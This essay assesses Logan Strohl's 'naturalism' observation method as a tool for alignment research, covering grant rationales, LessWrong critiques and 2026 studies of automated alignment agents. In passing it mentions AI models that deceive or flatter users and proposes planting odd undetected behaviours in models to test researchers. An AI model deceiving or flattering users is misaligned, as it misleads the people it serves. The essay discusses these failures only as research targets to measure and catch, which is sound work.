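Observation might also help researchers with their own thinking, whatever concept they are studying. Commenting on Strohl's workshop, Raemon argued that people who notice in fine detail what is going on in their heads can tell which mental habits are worth reinforcing. He also thought it might have been better to give his own participants a physics problem containing an abstract object and have them list as many of the object's properties as they could, so that they had more to use in looking for solutions. This is a more specific research proposal than most of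 what Strohl has published, but Raemon was describing what he might have done differently.

Another reader compared the workshop to learning general relativity, where it had helped to picture a symmetric tensor as a fuzzy, squished egg that stretches and squeezes whatever it engulfs. With enough intuition like this, the reader said, people often see the answer to a problem long before they derive it. That is a good reason to get to know a subject very well. But physicists had already worked out what a tensor is, so the comparison offers little evidence about fields whose concepts are still in doubt.

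### Why the fund paid for it

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Strohl $80,000 in its 2021 round. Habryka described the project as an attempt to help researchers in alignment and related pre-paradigmatic fields with philosophically confusing questions. He considered progress on such questions one of the key bottlenecks in thinking about the long-term future, substantially more so than the number of people involved. In his experience, additional researchers struggled to find ways to contribute, and most people already in the field had trouble using others' work in their own thinking.

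Habryka was more optimistic about Strohl's approach than he would usually be about new thinking techniques because it seemed to descend from Gendlin's Focusing. Researchers had often told him that Focusing was the single most useful thinking technique, next to rough numerical estimates. He also had many very positive references for Strohl from people who had worked with Strohl at CFAR and from early participants in the naturalism programme. He had worked with Strohl at a few workshops and had been impressed.

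These are reasonable grounds for a small grant, but they are mostly about Focusing and Strohl. Only the early participants could comment on naturalism, and Habryka doesn't report what they said or whether any of them did alignment research. When he wrote, Strohl had published only *Catching the Spark* from the planned series.

Habryka thought the project would very likely not produce much value. He supported it because he saw at least some chance that it would help a substantial number of future alignment researchers in a way few other projects could.

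He gave no figures, but a rough calculation shows how such a bet can make sense. In the same report, Gleave says he would weakly favour paying $100 for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time. At that price, $80,000 buys 800 hours. If naturalism had a one in ten chance of working, it would need to save 8,000 hours when it did work to break even, or two 40-hour weeks for each of a hundred researchers. Someone could therefore approve the grant while expecting the method to fail, so outsiders can learn very little from the grant about whether the method works.

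Habryka also liked Strohl's plan to work closely with a few interested researchers and to favour practical settings over long, theoretical blog posts. He thought armchair theories of how to think usually turn out ungrounded and hard to use. Strohl went on to teach people individually, but the first full series they published was the abstract *Intro to Naturalism*. Strohl later said they wrote it mostly for themselves and published it because funders' patience has a reasonable limit.

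### From pre-theoretic fields to rationality

The fund's short descriptions of its grants to Strohl changed over time. The first grant, in 2021, was for "an investigative method to improve traction in pre-theoretic fields". *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a second grant of $80,000, decided in May 2022, to further develop "a branch of rationality focused on patient and direct observation", but gives no reasons for it beyond that description. A third grant, in 2023, was for work on the art of rationality.

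Descriptions of about a dozen words are weak evidence. The fund supports rationality projects with no stated link to alignment, including meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, so Strohl didn't need to mention alignment to qualify. In 2022 Strohl still said that the work was eventually, probably, aimed at alignment. But the change fits what Strohl has said about their own interests.

About two years after publishing *Intro to Naturalism*, Strohl described a larger vision in which people would test the method and adapt it to many fields, from alignment research to metallurgy and computational ethnomusicology. Strohl had an intuition, "even a little gears-y", that it would be useful for alignment in particular. On LessWrong, "gears-y" describes an understanding whose working parts a person could spell out. This makes the claim stronger than a vague hope, but it is still much weaker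 than a finding because Strohl did not spell out those parts, so nobody else can examine the reasoning.

In the same passage, Strohl wrote that they were a rationality developer "by passion and profession", and that the version of naturalism they understood best was tailored to investigating how human minds work. Strohl expected the finished work to be more narrowly about rationality than *Intro to Naturalism*, though that might change if someone funded a far more ambitious project and perhaps also found Strohl a cofounder with complementary skills.

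## Three doubts: speed, verification and relevance

An alignment researcher considering naturalism might doubt that it is fast enough, that anyone can check whether it works, or that it has much to do with AI. No alignment researcher seems to have published a critique on any of these grounds. The direct criticism comes from LessWrong readers. Raemon questioned whether undirected observation is worth the time, and a commenter called Dagon asked what the method adds to ordinary inquiry, but neither was writing about alignment. The doubt about relevance draws on a wider debate about how young fields make progress, which isn't about Strohl.

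### Speed

In his review of *Patient Observation*, Raemon writes that Strohl's "openness" could mean looking at something from many angles, which he accepts, or paying attention without a goal or anything particular to look for. He believes the second would do some good, but doubts that it would be as useful as paying attention with a purpose.

Raemon also doesn't recognise himself in Strohl's account of impatience. Strohl thinks impatient people want certainty, but Raemon usually wants something "good enough to get back to some other thing, even if uncertain". At other times he is bored or defensive. He once replied to a comment on his post mainly to say he had already thought of the point, and later noticed that he might have missed a distinction the commenter had seen. If Raemon is typical, a researcher could be comfortable with uncertainty and still not want to spend months observing.

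Strohl's procedure is more directed than the essay suggests, though. From the second phase onwards, a student watches for a particular sensation they chose because it seemed likely to be relevant to their question. Raemon's objection therefore applies mainly to the early weeks, when the student doesn't yet know what to watch for.

When someone asked how Strohl makes space for the practice, Strohl answered that it is mostly a matter of priorities. When something is unfamiliar, Strohl is more inclined to ask "How could I check it out for myself?" than to ask what Wikipedia would say. Strohl also uses a few tools, such as five-minute daily check-ins, a notebook in a back pocket and blocks of time for designing exercises. New students begin by doing nothing. Strohl asks those who go for walks to put their phones in airplane mode, and those who take the subway to leave their book in their bag.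 Strohl thinks students give up little besides immediate comfort.

The programme may therefore take fewer hours than "three months" suggests. Strohl gives no total, but if the daily practice takes fifteen minutes and a weekly meeting takes an hour, it comes to about 36 hours, less than a working week. A full study can take longer, since Strohl's study of "Hug the Query" included several hour-long sessions. Strohl also cites a rule of thumb from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, that half of a person's progress on a problem happens while they are doing something else, such as riding the bus. But someone who spends the bus ride watching for a sensation might do less of the idle thinking that the rule depends on.

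The calendar time is harder to reduce, because a student has to wait for the relevant experiences to happen. Strohl has described being "at war with the relatively dumb versions of startup culture aesthetics", but doubts that anyone can embrace naturalism wholeheartedly without either preserving the merits of rapid iteration or facing up to their loss. Strohl therefore concedes that there may be a trade-off, but doesn't seem to have published an account of how to handle it.

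Strohl accepts quick experiments when the stakes are low and the person has never tried to solve the problem before. But someone who starts by changing things doesn't know which moments matter, so Strohl recommends a gentler and more precise approach for stubborn problems and for cases where blind changes could do a lot of damage. By this standard, many questions about AI models call for quick experiments, since a researcher can retrain a small model in an afternoon and throw it away if nothing comes of it. Naturalism would be better suited to questions that many such experiments have failed to answer.

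The pace of AI makes the trade-off more pressing. A LessWrong commenter who was planning to review the essay, probably Raemon, saw that they needed more patience but didn't know how to relate to it when "so much stuff is happening so fast". That was before AI agents could do useful amounts of alignment research on their own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

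Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems for which people had proposed one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

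Another of their results matters more for naturalism. The 30 runs they started from a human idea performed about as well as the 30 in which they let the agents choose their own direction. If naturalism mainly helps people have better initial ideas, it probably adds little on problems that already have a good benchmark.

The case is better for research that nobody can score automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.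 Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up.

Agents have a similar weakness when choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose experiments based on recent papers about language processing, and ran them all. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but the evidence didn't show that an agent's favourite was better than the experiment it wrote down first. Kanke also cites a 2026 assessment by the evaluation organisation METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas.

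So human judgement about which questions to ask, which naturalism is supposed to improve, is still valuable, but it may not be for long. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments on eight machine-learning tasks with quick feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human experts to reach the same results, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, roughly the length of a naturalism course. The trend may not hold for alignment questions with slow or unclear feedback, but a researcher who starts naturalism training now should want it to help within weeks.

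There may also be quicker ways to improve judgement. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, agreement with other researchers was 53%. Afterwards, it was 68% for the judgements that people were strongly confident in. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the less confident judgements, and people can agree and still be wrong. But a conversation takes far less time than three months of practice, and researchers sometimes found that one of them had misread the proposal.

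Nobody seems to have run a fair test of naturalism. Such a test would assign each of a group of stuck researchers to naturalism, quick experiments or discussion with a colleague, for the same number of hours. Other researchers, without knowing who did what, would then judge whether each person had ended up with a better question.

### Verification

Strohl's introductory series only explains the method, so it can reasonably do without evidence, but a funder or a busy researcher needs some way to tell whether naturalism works. Soon after the Long-Term Future Fund announced its 2021 grant, a commenter asked what signs of success the fund or Strohl hoped to see.

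The same commenter said, with low confidence, that the project's goals faintly resembled those of Leverage Research, a controversial organisation that had developed its own techniques for studying and changing how people think. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended the grant, replied that he had never been very excited about Leverage's work and wouldn't want to support more of it. He objected mainly to its methods. He thought Leverage had been very inward-looking, and he preferred people to develop techniques by trying to help those outside their own organisation. He also thought it had made many wrong assumptions about how the mind works, in a package called Connection Theory. Strohl seemed to him much less insular and seemed to make fewer such assumptions.

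This is a reasonable distinction, and Strohl has since published the procedure in enough detail for strangers to try it and criticize it. But their attempts can reveal that the technique fails only if someone collects the results.

Habryka said that evaluation would be difficult because the work was at such an early stage, but he named several things he would look for. The public record on each is thin:

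- He wanted to see whether the people working with Strohl seemed to benefit. Some say they did, in the handful of short first-hand reports that are public.
- He hoped participants would cite the programme as a major influence on their research practice and career choices, which he considered quite plausible. Only one or two of those reports mention research at all, and none mentions alignment.
- In the long run, he hoped some of Strohl's ideas would make their way "into the groundwater", as Focusing had. He thought a substantial fraction of the alignment researchers he dealt with had learned techniques related to Focusing. There is no sign that naturalism has spread anywhere near as far.
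- He expected to try the material on his own research problems, and perhaps to have colleagues try it and debate which parts worked. He doesn't seem to have published what came of this.

Researchers may have benefited without writing about it, and Habryka probably knows more than he has published. The fund's later grants to Strohl are a weak sign that it wasn't badly disappointed.

LessWrong's *Naturalism* tag page shows a score of 193, based on readers' votes, for the opening essay of the introductory series. A curator recommended the whole series to anyone looking to "level-up", but noted that they hadn't yet had time to follow its guidance. These responses show that the ideas appeal to people, but they don't show that the practice works. In the clearest case of someone other than Strohl teaching the material, Raemon's physics event, the exercise failed.

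In an essay about the experimentation phase, Strohl wrote that people ordinarily begin solving a problem by experimenting. Dagon objected in the comments that everyone starts from observation, and thought Strohl seemed to be arguing against a strawman. Dagon asked for a very simple explanation of the method and what Strohl was comparing it with, and suspected that naturalism was just a set of tools to use alongside ordinary empirical methods.

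Raemon replied that the right comparison is with what people do by default. He called it obviously true that hardly anyone spends weeks observing a single phenomenon. Dagon said he hadn't thought of that comparison, since he knew of nobody who recommends trying things without much effort to understand them. Strohl agreed with Raemon but denied arguing against anything. Strohl compared the series to a book on how to tend a vegetable patch, not one on why raised beds are better than every other kind of gardening. The series is intended for readers who already want to learn something like this. Dagon apologised for overreacting to the opening and said he had found parts of the series worth learning, but he still couldn't see anything coherent enough to deserve a name.

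Strohl's comparison is a good answer to the charge of arguing badly, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to learn the method. The reader of a gardening book can see by autumn whether the vegetables came up, and can compare them with a neighbour's. A naturalist often ends with a new way of seeing something, and feeling that they see more clearly is weak evidence that they do.

The reader rpglover64, who was trying the method without taking the course, suggests a partial remedy in *rpglover64's shortform*. They agree that studying natural things helps people avoid fooling themselves, but point out that a clear marker of success does too. Their example is repairing the corner of a wall, where chunks of filler kept tearing out and the corner was obviously not crisp. An alignment researcher could borrow this idea by deciding in advance what a successful study would let them do, such as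 predict which of two models will conceal a mistake more often.

To answer the doubt properly, Strohl or someone else would need to follow everyone who begins the course, including those who drop out, and ask them months later what had changed in their work. Independent judges could then compare the participants' research questions from before and after the course. Baig and colleagues found that expert judges often disagree about research proposals, so the sample would have to be fairly large.

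### Relevance

Naturalism mostly involves observing human experience, while alignment research is about AI systems. A researcher could become very good at noticing their own confusion without learning anything new about why a model deceives its users.

Alignment researchers disagree about how a young field matures, and this affects how much the gap matters. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks many people on LessWrong misunderstand the word "pre-paradigmatic". He reads Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularised the idea of paradigms, as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already consider important. Kwa therefore advises researchers to find out which problems their colleagues in other camps care about and solve some of them. He thinks researchers are wrong to expect a paradigm to emerge from explaining their ways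 of thinking to one another. On this view, a naturalist study contributes to the field only if it leads to a result that impresses people with no interest in naturalism.

Kwa isn't against conceptual work. He says people have to develop their own way of thinking before they can solve anything with it, and he believes physics and biology both went through an early period when reducing confusion was productive. He is less sure what stage AI is at. He repeats a story about biology that he heard from the interpretability researcher David Bau. In the 1940s and 1950s, John von Neumann and others tried to work out the secrets of life from first principles and made little progress, but Crick, Franklin and Watson found the structure of DNA using X-ray data.

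A commenter who studied neuroscience disagreed. Erwin Schrödinger had argued in 1944 that the molecule of heredity must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable but not repetitive, and the discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with guiding their search. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have collected ever finer data for a century, and many still say they barely understand the brain. When the commenter studied whether the whole cortex works in the same way, there were a huge number of papers on its structure, but without a theory it was impossible to tell which findings mattered.

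This defence of early conceptual work only partly supports naturalism. The commenter wants theory to come first, and calls collecting data without even a rough guess "shots in the dark". They describe natural history before Darwin, the tradition Strohl took the name from, as mostly people compiling what they had seen and where. They could see Strohl's method, in which observation comes before theory, the same way. But they also think breakthroughs are usually rare because people need to look at existing data differently, and they note that Darwin took over a year to get from selection by breeders to selection in nature. Strohl's exercises are meant to help with that kind of step.

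Another participant in the debate offered a sensible compromise, in which individual researchers ask whether an idea is helping them understand, while everyone else judges them by the problems they solve. Under this compromise, naturalism could help researchers understand, but others would still judge it by whether it helped solve problems.

*agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a LessWrong page about the attempt to work out in theory what an agent is, includes a different defence of abstract research. The argument is that nobody knows whether most empirical safety work is relevant either, and that it is better to mostly fail at problems whose solutions would help than to solve problems whose solutions wouldn't. This is a fair warning against studying whatever is easiest to measure, but it can't show that naturalism is relevant, because the same uncertainty applies to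 studying one's own experience.

The best reply to the doubt is that some alignment research already relies on human impressions. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires researchers to attribute beliefs and intentions to a model accurately. Someone who knows what prompts them to say that a model "wants" something may be less likely to say it wrongly. Someone also has to notice a new kind of failure before anyone can measure it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main limits of automated alignment research, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. A patient observer might notice such a failure early, but only if they were observing the models.

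Some people already do this. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo has called Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for long, open-ended interactions with language models, "the Jane Goodall of AI". Goodall is one of Strohl's own examples of a naturalist, but Ngo was describing someone who watches the models themselves, not endorsing Strohl's method. Observing models also has a practical advantage over introspection, since other people can read the transcripts and try the same prompts.

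Strohl's training might still make people better at that work, and this would be fairly easy to test. Someone could train several models, each to have an odd behavior that no standard benchmark measures, then have researchers who had taken the course and equally experienced researchers who hadn't examine them. If the trained group found more of the behaviors in the same time, naturalism would have a clear use in alignment research.
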